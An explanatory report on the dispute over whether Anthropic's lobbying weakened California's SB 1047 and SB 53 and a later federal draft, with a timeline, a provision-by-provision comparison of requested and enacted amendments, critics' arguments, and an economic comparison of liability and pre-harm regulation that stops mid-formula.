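# The Criticism That Anthropic's Lobbying Weakened Stronger AI Safety Bills

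## The bills, the company and the charge

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that trains the Claude models and presents itself as the safety-minded developer in its industry. Since 2024, some advocates of binding rules against catastrophic AI risk have accused it of using its influence to weaken AI safety bills. They first made the accusation over two California bills, SB 1047 and then SB 53, and repeated it in October 2026 over a draft federal law that Anthropic's own staff had written. The company answers that the stronger bills could not have become law, and that a modest law does more than a strict bill that a governor has vetoed.

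All of these bills concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable and expensive models. Each bill has its own definition of that group; SB 1047 covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Each also uses numbers to define catastrophic risk. SB 1047 defined it as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the thresholds in current state bills at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

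### Anthropic's own policy as a model for law

Anthropic wrote and voluntarily adopted a plan called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under it, the company tests each new generation of models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and tightens its safeguards and security when a model crosses a set threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar documents. This report calls them safety frameworks, and SB 1047 used the term "safety and security protocol".

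The policy matters to the dispute because Anthropic offered it to legislators as a template. In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) proposed that the law should require every frontier developer to publish such a plan but let each company decide its content. A company that already has a plan would have to do little more to comply with such a law. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, backed SB 53 a year later, he told KQED that the disclosure it requires "is something that Anthropic actually already does". He took this as proof that other large companies could bear the burden too, though a critic can conclude from it that Anthropic supports only rules that add nothing to its own burden.

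### The two California bills

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It was the first serious attempt by an American state to regulate the most powerful models, and most of the large AI companies fought it. An Assembly committee passed it with substantial amendments in August, both houses approved the amended bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

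Newsom then appointed a working group of academics and industry experts to recommend an approach, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to fit its findings. Anthropic endorsed the bill, attributing its support to "careful consideration of the lessons learned" from SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Winshell (2025) reported that day, in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

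### Who can change a bill, and when

A California bill must pass the Senate and the Assembly before it goes to the governor. In each house, a policy committee examines the bill's substance, and the Appropriations Committee examines its cost to the state and can stop it there. The whole house then holds a floor vote. If the second house changes the text, the first house votes again on the changed version. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but the legislature last did so in 1979, so a veto is in practice final.

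Most of the power over a bill's wording lies in the committee stage, when the author can amend the bill and a committee can require amendments before letting it through. Floor amendments are possible but come late. The governor cannot edit the bill and can only accept or reject it as a whole, so his preferences shape it in advance, through the author's guesses about what he will sign. In August 2024, Wiener explained in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that he had amended SB 1047 in large part to improve its chances with lawmakers and with Newsom. He added, "I would not agree to amendments that would make it weak."

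Anthropic had no vote on the bill, but it could write to the people who decided on it. In July 2024, about three weeks before the Assembly Appropriations Committee acted, it sent a letter to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, with a copy to Wiener. Those weeks were the last good opportunity to change the text. Anthropic's next letter went to Newsom on 21 August, when the bill had cleared the committee and was awaiting a vote of the full Assembly. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who opposed the bill, credited the amendments to the people who formally made them, acknowledging the efforts of "the author of the bill and the State Assembly" before repeating their objections.

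The timing was different for SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed on 8 September 2025, a week after Wiener had narrowed the bill and four days before the legislature's deadline. An endorsement that late could help the bill pass but could hardly change its contents. If Anthropic shaped the bill, it did so earlier and mostly out of public view.

### Four kinds of rule

Pre-harm enforcement is the state's power to penalise or stop a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. Health inspectors, for example, can close a restaurant kitchen because its refrigerator is broken, before any customer falls ill.

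Liability after harm means having to pay only once harm has occurred. A shopkeeper who leaves ice on the front step owes nothing unless somebody slips, but may then owe a great deal. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic called this kind of regime a "deterrence model", on the reasoning that a shopkeeper who fears having to pay will clear the ice.

A transparency law makes developers publish and follow their own safety framework and report incidents, without setting what the framework must achieve. The state can fine a company that publishes nothing or lies about what it does, even before any harm occurs, but it cannot punish a company for having an honest but poor plan. Some bills add an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's models or audits its compliance.

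Preemption is when federal law overrides state law, and how much it overrides depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states can set a higher one, as California does. The nutrition panel on packaged food is a ceiling, because no state may require a different panel. One state's law can also act as a ceiling in another state, without any statute making it one, if legislators there come to treat it as the most they can hope to pass.

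### The charge

The case against Anthropic combines three claims, and each of them could be true while the others are false.

Critics claim that Anthropic removed strong provisions from a bill. Letters and successive bill texts make this their easiest claim to check. Anthropic requested the amendment to SB 1047 that Brookings considered the most significant, which took away the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before harm had occurred or was imminent. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz also traced many of the last amendments to the company, though he judged that they weakened the bill's protections only "somewhat" and welcomed many of the other changes. Anthropic could not remove provisions itself. Wiener and the committee made the changes, so the claim has to be that they would have kept the provisions if Anthropic had not objected.

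The charge also extends to bills after SB 1047, which allegedly took Anthropic's lighter model as their target. If this is right, the July letter did more damage after the veto than before it, because it gave legislators a respectable, company-approved version to copy. The broad pattern fits this claim, as CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals had failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" had become law. But the same pattern would appear if legislators had inferred from Newsom's veto what a governor would sign.

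Finally, critics maintain that a stronger law was attainable at the time. Most of the blame depends on this claim, because Anthropic's amendments helped to lose stronger protections only if a bill containing them could have passed. It is also the hardest claim to test, because only the amended version of SB 1047 reached Newsom, and he vetoed it.

### The reply

Amodei set out the fullest defence in a long post of December 2026. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, carries it in translation. He recalls that Anthropic concluded early on that the large AI companies loathed SB 1047, far more than they usually dislike legislation, and that it was almost certain to fail unless at least one of them became neutral or supportive. He is confident that the original text had no chance of becoming law. If so, the only way to get any law was to find a version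 that some of the industry could accept.

By his account, Amodei spent weeks drafting alternative structures for the bill, writing most of the letter proposing amendments, and trying to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. They still found the amended bill too strict, and Anthropic declined to concede more because it thought a weaker bill would no longer deserve support. Anthropic then sent Newsom a cautiously favourable letter, and Amodei phoned him. For SB 53, he says, Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft that became one of the inputs, and the bill's authors made concessions so that at least one other large company would become neutral. He credits the passage of SB 53 with opening the way for stronger bills in five other states, and for an Illinois law that he considers the strictest in the country.

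A second defence, which would hold even if the politics had been easier, is that nobody knew in 2024 which precautions worked. Anthropic wrote in its July letter that applying its own policy to a first product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities", and it warned that a state agency might require the wrong things and lock them in. On this argument, a law that made companies publish their plans and pay for disasters suited an immature field better than a stricter law, which could have made safety worse.

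The two defences are less compatible than Amodei's post suggests. If Anthropic thought enforcement before harm was a mistake, cutting it from the bill was more than a reluctant political concession. Amodei told KQED in September 2025 that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because precise testing rules would be too rigid and soon out of date. The account of what was politically possible relies heavily on private conversations that Amodei, an interested party, describes two years later. It may still be right, but the letters and votes of 2024 are better evidence where they exist.

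### Critics and defenders

Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent writer whose newsletter covers AI policy, has become one of the most persistent critics. He was fairly mild about the 2024 amendments, but his tone had changed by *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Another critic, Mikhail Samin, runs two small nonprofits, the AI Governance and Safety Institute and the AI Safety and Governance Fund, according to his own profile. Gary Marcus, who wrote *Taming Silicon Valley*, attacked the amendments more than the company. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he complained that the amended bill could be used only "after something really bad happens" and blamed the technology industry at large, but he still supported the bill. Nathan Calvin, who defended SB 1047 to KQED in August 2024, was then senior policy counsel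 at the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill.

Anthropic's case comes mainly from Amodei, its co-founder Jack Clark and Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team. Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, signed the July 2024 letter. Wiener, whose bill Anthropic is accused of weakening, is probably the company's most useful defender. In September 2025 he called it "a courageous and steadfast champion for innovating safely and responsibly". He had just received its endorsement and needed votes that week, which is a reason to discount his praise, though perhaps not entirely.

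Opponents of regulation make the opposite criticism of Anthropic. The Decoder reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, accused the company of "regulatory capture" over its support for SB 53. In August 2026, he was still accusing Amodei of wanting too much regulation, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

### Timeline, July 2024 to December 2026

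- **23 July 2024:** Anthropic writes to Wicks that it will support SB 1047 if the legislature makes its amendments.
- **15 August 2024:** The Assembly Appropriations Committee passes the bill with changes, which its backers summarise in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.
- **21 August 2024:** Anthropic (2024) tells Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", but that it is not certain.
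- **Late August 2024:** Both houses pass SB 1047.
- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes it.
- **June 2025:** New York's legislature passes its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act.
- **8 September 2025:** Anthropic becomes the first large AI company to endorse SB 53.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act in New York. President Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws. Anthropic is the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, as Wu (2025), in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, reports.
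- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **Mid-2026:** Illinois approves SB 315, which makes outside evaluation compulsory. Anthropic publishes a framework calling for mandatory tests and audits that could block a model's release.
- **October 2026:** Anthropic's draft federal bill leaks, and safety advocates object. On 20 October Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company will rewrite it.
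- **7 December 2026:** News outlets report Amodei's post, in which he defends the company's record, concedes that the leaked draft went too far on preemption, and says federal rules should serve mainly as a floor.

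## What Anthropic asked to change in SB 1047 and what the legislature changed

California's legislature had already amended SB 1047 eight times when Anthropic wrote to Wicks in July 2024. The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1, according to a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), and Assembly committees were still revising it. Anthropic was responding to the 3 July version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

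That version covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety framework. The framework had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. It also had to specify the tests and results that would justify this assurance, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Every year a senior officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and from 2028 an outside auditor had to check it.

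A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certificates, write guidance that developers had to consider, and reset the computing threshold from 2027. The Attorney General could sue over a breach of any provision without having to show that anyone had been harmed. For breaches from 2026, a court could fine the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing that trained the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat breach. Since every covered model cost more than $100 million, the maximum fine for a first breach was at least $10 million.

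The July bill allowed fines without harm, but a judge could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The August amendments reversed this, which most press reports missed.

Some of the language Anthropic disliked was only three weeks old when the company sent its list of requested changes. On 3 July, legislators had made the bill stricter by extending the whistleblower rules to contractors and to warnings about any dangerous model, whether or not the bill covered it. In the same revision, they also loosened the audit rule. The previous draft would have required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release, starting in 2028, while the new one required only an annual audit.

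### The letter of 23 July

Anthropic (2024) told Wicks that it did not support the bill as written and asked for fifteen changes, six major and nine minor. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", under which every frontier developer would have a safety framework, tell the public the truth about it, and have some incentive to make it work. Anthropic attributed the opposition largely to the rest of the bill.

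Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement. Under its alternative, the state could act before a catastrophe only if a developer failed to write, publish or implement a framework, if the developer made materially false statements about the framework, or if the public faced an imminent catastrophic risk. Since companies would decide the content of their own frameworks, the Frontier Model Division would have no standards to write, and Anthropic asked the legislature to abolish it. Anthropic also said that the new regulators would lack "firsthand experience developing frontier models" and might harm startups as well as large companies.

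In exchange, Anthropic proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its framework fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. No court would blame the laptop's maker, who cannot prevent the misuse, but an AI developer can in principle train a model to refuse. Critics doubt that liability can replace penalties imposed before a disaster, because a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company that caused it.

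Anthropic gave more practical reasons for its other requests. It said that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would distract the people handling them, and asked for 15 days. It wanted to drop the requirement that cloud providers identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model, because federal rules already required this. It feared that the broad whistleblower language would let employees leak trade secrets over matters with little connection to catastrophe, and that the contractor rules might cover even food vendors. It also proposed keeping a few copies of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, in highly secure storage instead of deleting them all, because deletion would destroy a very costly asset.

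Anthropic promised to support the bill only if the legislature made all of these changes. It said it "may or may not" support the bill if the legislature made only some of them.

### Provision by provision

The Appropriations Committee approved its changes on 15 August. The legislature amended the text on 19 August and again on 22 August, according to FastDemocracy's dated history of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The last column below is based on the final version, which the California Legislature (2024) passed on 28 and 29 August.

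| Provision | Text of 3 July | Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for any breach; no harm needed | Before harm, enforce only the duty to have, publish and follow a framework, honesty about it, and imminent catastrophic risk | Same maximums, but only if the breach causes death, injury, theft or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety |
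| Court orders | Only after harm or with an imminent risk | Same limits as for fines | Available for any breach, under California's ordinary rules on injunctions |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Company decides the content; its quality helps a court judge "reasonable care" after a catastrophe | Duty of "reasonable care"; the framework's quality is one factor in judging it |
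| Frontier Model Division | New body for guidance, review of certificates and thresholds | Abolish; the Government Operations Agency may raise the threshold | Gone; that agency updates thresholds, issues guidance and writes binding rules for auditors |
| Customer identification by cloud providers | Required | Delete | Required, with a maximum fine of $50,000 for a first breach |
| Uniform public pricing of models and computing | Required | Delete | Gone |
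| What whistleblowers may report | Breaches of the bill's safety duties, or unreasonable risk from any model | Only false statements about the framework or breaches of it | As in July |
| Contractors | Same bans on silencing and retaliation as developers; own notices and reporting channels | Cover the developer's employees only | Same bans; contractors' staff may use the developer's channel |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
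| Model weights | Court may order deletion | Secure storage instead | No mention of deletion or secure storage |
| Detail of tests | Repeatable tests, with results that would suffice, set out before training | Less precision | Testing procedure before training; repeatable records before release |
| Use of a model for testing | Developer must assess the model before using it | Remove the contradiction | Training and evaluation do not count as use |
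| Perjury | Applies to compliance certificates | Remove | Gone |
| Definition of catastrophe | Includes "other grave harms" of similar severity | Delete that clause; exclude US military and intelligence operations | Clause stays; exception where a federal contract strictly conflicts |
| Publication | Copy of the framework to the Division | Publish a redacted version; keep a copy for five years | Publish a redacted version; Attorney General may see the full one |
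| Fine-tuned models | New covered model from 3 × 10²⁵ operations | From $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | From 3 × 10²⁵ operations, if the cost exceeds $10 million |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2028 | None | Yearly from 2026 |

### Was the result "halfway"?

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) described the new bill to Newsom as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". This is fair as a count of requests. The legislature granted five of the fifteen in full: it removed the pricing rule and the perjury penalty, fixed the contradiction about testing, required publication, and made the quality of a framework relevant to reasonable care. It refused the requests on customer identification, what whistleblowers may report and the reporting deadline, and very nearly refused the one on the definition of catastrophe. It partly granted the other six.

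But Anthropic said its main concern was pre-harm enforcement, and on that issue it got more than half of what it asked for. Under the July text, a developer that trained a covered model in 2026 without writing any framework could have been fined $10 million or more. The final text allowed such a fine only if the developer's failure caused harm or an imminent threat.

The legislature seems to have cut pre-harm fines further than Anthropic asked. Anthropic had said that, even before any harm, the state should still police failure to write or publish a framework and lying about one. It did not specify whether the state should use fines or court orders, and a lie might break other state laws anyway. But the final bill itself set no fine for either offence without harm or a threat. Critics who blame Anthropic for the loss of all pre-harm fines are therefore blaming it for somewhat more than it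 requested.

In contrast, the final text let the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, for any breach of the bill. It dropped the July condition that a model must first have caused harm or posed an imminent risk. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, this brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a judge can grant an injunction only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. That standard would have been hard to meet, but the Attorney General could have tried to meet it before anyone was hurt. The final text therefore does not support the reports by several news outlets that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

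Amodei complained to Newsom that the Attorney General "retains broad authority" to seek injunctions over any part of the bill, even before anyone was harmed. "Retains" is an odd word here, because the July text had limited that power to dangerous cases. He was right that enforcement before harm had survived, though in a narrower form. The press shorthand also overstated how much harm was needed for a fine. A breach that caused any death, injury or property damage was enough.

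Amodei also worried about the audits. The Government Operations Agency took over three of the Frontier Model Division's jobs and could now issue binding regulations for auditors, whereas the Division could only have advised them. Auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care, and developers would have to publish redacted copies of the auditors' reports. Amodei worried that if the state wrote the audit rules badly, it could end up setting safety standards after all. Someone who wanted a strong bill could have seen that possibility as an advantage. The audits would also have started two years earlier than in the July text. Anthropic had not asked for that change, and it cannot be counted as weakening the bill.

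One of Anthropic's requests made the bill stricter. Under the July text, developers would have sent their safety frameworks to a state office, which would have published summaries of its findings. Anthropic asked that developers be required to publish the frameworks, and the final text included this requirement. It would have applied to competitors that, unlike Anthropic, had not yet published a framework.

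"Halfway" was accurate about the number of changes but understated the most important one. Most of the requests that failed were ones Anthropic had ranked lower or ones whose burden fell on others, such as the cloud companies.

### How much of the change was Anthropic's doing

In a statement on 15 August, which TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quoted, Wiener said that the amendments "do not reflect 100% of the changes requested by Anthropic" but that he had accepted a number of "very reasonable" ones. The next day, in a post that Maginative reproduced, he thanked AI developers, startups and academics in general for their feedback.

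Reporters divided the credit for the amendments differently. TechCrunch's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote*, attributed several of them to "AI firm Anthropic and other opponents". WebJosh's *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, a repost of another news report, said that Wiener had made concessions to appease OpenAI, Meta and Google, and that the changes "also reflect some suggestions" from Anthropic. The reports were more definite about the most important change. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* traced the new limit on the Attorney General to Anthropic, and Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group, listed looser liability among the changes Anthropic had recommended. Both relied at least partly on TechCrunch, so neither is independent confirmation.

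The legislature might well have dropped the Frontier Model Division even if Anthropic had never written, which shows how hard it can be to attribute a change to the company. Many others also wanted the Division gone. Maginative reported a widespread worry that it would lack the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving technology. Wiener cited California's massive budget deficit when he spoke to KQED about the bill's chances, and Pluribus News noted that dropping the Division would probably make the bill cheaper, which mattered to the Appropriations Committee.

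Meta's objections also overlapped with Anthropic's. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained to lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist", the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. Anthropic similarly argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. Meta did not offer Wiener a fix, and its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix" in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). But Anthropic gave Wiener a list with section numbers, and was the first large developer to publicly show it was willing to work with him.

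Three matches with Anthropic's letter make it likely that Wiener's staff consulted it when revising the bill. Anthropic suggested $10 million as the threshold at which fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, creates a new covered model, and that figure is in the final text. It proposed that the Government Operations Agency take over the computing threshold, and the legislature chose that agency. It also said that developers could not sensibly specify every test before a training run lasting months, and the bill's backers gave almost the same reason for moving the detailed records to the time of release.

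However, a match between Anthropic's requests and the final bill does not always show influence. Anthropic asked for courts to consider the quality of a developer's framework when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and the final text included this. But the July bill already contained much of this idea. It required the Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions on whether a developer's framework was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar developers. When the legislature removed the Division, it moved the comparison into the bill itself.

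The limit on fines is the change most plausibly due to Anthropic. It was the first item in the letter, reporters linked it to the company by name, and no other opponent is on record as offering to support the bill in return for it. The bill's backers said only that it answered "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement", without naming anyone. Wiener also had other reasons to soften the bill, since most of the industry was attacking it. Anthropic probably decided the form of the concession, but it is less certain whether Wiener would have made a similar one without the company.

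The amendments did not win over the main opponents. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that they were "more about optics than substance" and did little for academics and open-source developers. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI publicly opposed the bill the following week and argued for federal rules instead.

### What the critics said about the letters

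Safety advocates reacted to the July letter within days, mostly in online discussions. One of them assessed each request and reached a mixed verdict. He thought taking away the Attorney General's power to sue over a grossly inadequate framework would remove the bill's main means of preventing a catastrophe, though he admitted that the same power could let the state impose pointless costs. He also asked who would judge a framework's quality after a disaster. If courts did, they would be harder for companies to capture than a new agency but would lack technical expertise.

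He sided with Anthropic on other points. He wanted the pricing rule removed and did not mind losing the perjury clause. He was less sympathetic to the complaint about repeatable tests, since a company that cannot write down its test procedure precisely may not be able to carry it out reliably. He expected Anthropic's version of the bill to do much less than the July text, for good or ill, and he found the requests hard to reconcile with a fear of extinction. But he was unsure whether even the July text would do more good than harm.

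Other commenters saw a contradiction in Anthropic's position on timing. In August Amodei wrote that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years. These commenters argued that, if so, the state had to start building a competent regulator at once, because that also takes years. One reply was that a company could expect dangerous models soon and still think federal security agencies should deal with them, rather than a new state office. Another commenter supported the bill and wished Anthropic would too, but thought its fear of overeager enforcement was reasonable.

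Some also complained that Anthropic discussed only people misusing AI and ignored the danger of AI systems acting against human wishes. This is true of the August letter, but in July Anthropic had named "the potential for AI systems to act autonomously in destructive ways" as one of the two risks it took seriously.

Samin later made the harshest version of the case, accusing Anthropic of working hard to water the bill down and of trying to kill it. Where his argument can be checked against the letters, he overstates what Anthropic asked for. He writes that the company opposed any form of pre-harm enforcement, but it accepted three forms. He writes that it opposed requiring safety frameworks, but it proposed requiring them and objected to the state deciding their content. He also writes that it wanted to remove the whistleblower protections, but it wanted to narrow them, though severely. The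 bill would have protected an employee who warned the state about a dangerous model only if the warning concerned the employer's own framework.

Samin also disputes the word "halfway". By his count, the legislature met five of Anthropic's requests fully and three partly, and refused only the longer reporting deadline. His count omits the customer identification rule, which stayed in the bill, unless the lower fine counts as a partial success. His broader point is stronger, because Anthropic got most of what it wanted on enforcement.

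Samin is right about the form of the August letter. Groups that support a California bill normally write "support" in the subject line, so that the governor's staff can sort the letters. In July Anthropic had written "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" there. In August it put only the bill's number and Wiener's name, and Amodei wrote that the benefits probably exceeded the costs without asking Newsom to sign. Samin guesses that Anthropic left out "support" so that it could tell its staff that it backed the bill and tell its investors that it did not. Anthropic broke no promise, since it had made its support conditional on all fifteen changes. Samin also grants that other AI companies behaved worse, and that the letter did more good than silence would have, because it undercut the claim that the bill would ruin the industry.

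Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, objected to Anthropic's requests on procedural grounds. He called them a cynical move because they fell under so many committees that each could have claimed another chance to stop the bill. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted the bill to focus on frontier AI safety rather than on rules that could not adapt. The committee adopted part of the list and sent the bill directly to the Assembly floor without the feared delay, but it is unknown whether the full list would have caused one.

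### The claim that Anthropic was worse in private

The more serious accusations concern what Anthropic did in private, and the evidence for them is much weaker. Samin says the company's leaders first told employees that state AI laws would create a harmful "patchwork" and that only federal law was worth supporting. He says they wrote the July letter only after staff objected, and that they kept trying to kill the bill while presenting themselves as constructive. He also says Anthropic's opposition made some other groups less willing to spend resources on the bill. He does not name his sources, to protect them, but says he saw supporting documents in some cases.

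Public documents support a small part of this. Anthropic did prefer federal law to a "patchwork of state regulations", a phrase it used when it endorsed SB 53 a year later. But in his August letter Amodei argued that California should not wait, because Congress would probably not act in time. Neither document shows what the leaders told their staff, or whether anyone lobbied to kill the bill.

Samin makes a similar claim about the customer identification rule, saying that Anthropic lobbied very hard against it for the sake of Amazon, an Anthropic investor and a large cloud provider. The rule applied to whoever operated the computers, so it would have affected Amazon more than Anthropic, and Anthropic's written request to delete it is public. These facts make the motive plausible, but they fit equally well with Anthropic's own explanation that the rule duplicated federal requirements. One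 commenter who had no firm view on the rule pointed out that this explanation depended on the federal requirements lasting, and that a new president could repeal any that rested on an executive order. If Anthropic did lobby for Amazon, it achieved little beyond a smaller fine.

A vaguer version of the charge had circulated since the summer of 2024. An advocate wrote that several people in Washington and the European Union had told him that Anthropic opposed regulation more firmly in private than in public. When he asked for confirmation on the record of what Anthropic had said and at which meeting, they all declined. He thought the July letter could be explained without the claim, because Amodei and Clark had already argued against strong regulation in public.

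People who deal with a powerful company may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and several separate reports are stronger evidence than one. But outsiders cannot tell whether these reports are separate, or whether "opposed" meant wanting to stop the bill or raising the same objections that Anthropic put in writing. Amodei later said that he pressed other companies to soften their opposition. His account contradicts Samin's and also describes private conversations. Emails or notes from those weeks could show which account is right, but neither side has published any.

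## Penalties before harm compared with liability after harm

Anthropic's main request was to replace most penalties before a disaster with liability after one. This change would have weakened the bill only slightly if the fear of liability makes developers just as careful, but if it doesn't, the critics have a point when they say the change would have gutted the bill. Economists have compared the two approaches since the early 1980s, and many of their findings depend on how large the harm is relative to what the company can pay.

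### How each approach changes a developer's conduct

The July text of SB 1047 required a developer to write a safety framework, test its model and build in safeguards. The state could learn of a serious gap from the developer's yearly certificate, an auditor or a whistleblower. The Attorney General could then sue, and a court could fine the developer. A developer that expected this would close the gap in advance if doing so cost less than the likely fine. A developer that thought its model was safe would still have this incentive, because it could be fined even if no harm occurred. But the threat of a fine would not help if the state missed the gap or required the wrong precautions.

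Under liability, victims or the Attorney General sue after a disaster, and a court decides whether the developer's carelessness contributed to the harm. A developer looking ahead estimates the chance of a disaster, the chance of losing in court and the amount it would have to pay, and takes every precaution that costs less than it saves. Nobody in government has to know which precautions work, but the developer has to believe that a disaster could happen and have enough money for the payment to matter.

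Anthropic's proposal and the final bill both relied on negligence, which makes liability depend on fault. Ball (2025) explains in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a developer that meets the standard of care owes nothing, while one that falls short can owe damages even if a customer misused the model. If a single precaution is enough to bring a developer up to that standard, taking it can therefore spare the developer all of the damages.

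### The case against waiting for harm

In August 2024, a Vox article accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken SB 1047 and summarized the company's proposal as doing nothing until something had gone terribly wrong. It quoted Tegmark, who said this was "like banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials". The FDA, the American drug regulator, reviews a new drug's trials before a company may sell it. The article also pointed to aviation, where safety standards are enforceable, and to social media companies, which made voluntary commitments and then fought attempts to make them law.

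Tegmark's comparison with the FDA is a fair argument for acting before harm, but it makes the July bill sound stronger than it was. Neither the July text nor the final one required developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model. The developer decided whether its model was safe enough, and it had up to 30 days after the release to send the state its first statement of compliance. The FDA also has long experience judging trials, and no AI regulator had comparable experience in 2024.

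The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the industry just as sharply but was less worried by the amendments. In *The Tech Industry Is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI* (2024), he wrote that Anthropic seemed to have got most of its biggest request, but he thought losing fines before harm weakened the bill less than it appeared to. He agreed with Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, who expected that "fancy lawyers will scare most companies into complying". A legal duty can change what a company does even when the penalty is remote, because its lawyers advise it to obey and its staff can point to the law. Lovely also noted that the amendments widened the Attorney General's power to seek court orders.

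Lovely was more worried about competition. If building a powerful model unsafely is faster or cheaper, he argued, companies in a race will do it, and the temptation grows as the models become more profitable. One company's caution cannot solve this, since its rivals can still cause the disaster. This is a good argument for binding rules, but it does not settle which kind, because liability binds rivals too. Lovely suggested that the industry fought SB 1047 partly because "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability", which would be odd if companies did not take liability seriously. However, liability is a weaker deterrent for companies with little money, because they have less to lose.

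### Anthropic's case for liability

Anthropic argued that liability avoids the risk of the state choosing the wrong precautions, because the developer chooses them based on what it knows about its own model and can change them as it learns more.

Amodei did not think publishing a safety framework was enough. He told Newsom in August that a company could announce very weak practices and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". Anthropic therefore wanted a stronger incentive to back up the framework. Besides liability, it suggested regulating insurance or licensing competing private regulators, an idea that Jack Clark had developed with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. By that reasoning SB 53 is incomplete. It has no liability rule, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it limits fines to $1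 million.

Anthropic opposed fixed rules for now, but Amodei wrote that they might make sense in two to three years and that they often work in mature industries such as aerospace. His disagreement with Vox over aviation was therefore largely about timing. He also thought serious misuse might be one to three years away, so by his own estimates a disaster could happen before the rules were in place.

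### The economics of the choice

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, is the standard comparison. It gives four considerations for choosing between the two approaches. Liability does better when companies know more about a risk than the regulator does. Regulation does better when companies could not pay for all the harm they cause, or when they might escape a lawsuit. The fourth consideration is the cost of running each system.

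For frontier AI, the first consideration favours Anthropic's position because developers know their models best. Running costs matter less than usual, since SB 1047 applied only to very expensive models and Anthropic thought complying with the amended bill was feasible. The other two considerations count against relying on liability.

Shavell made the argument precise in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let *x* be what a company spends on precautions, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society is best off when the company minimises

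*x + p(x) × h*.

The company, however, pays only if somebody sues, and it cannot pay more than it has. If *q* is the chance of a lawsuit after an accident and *y* is the company's assets, it minimises

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*,

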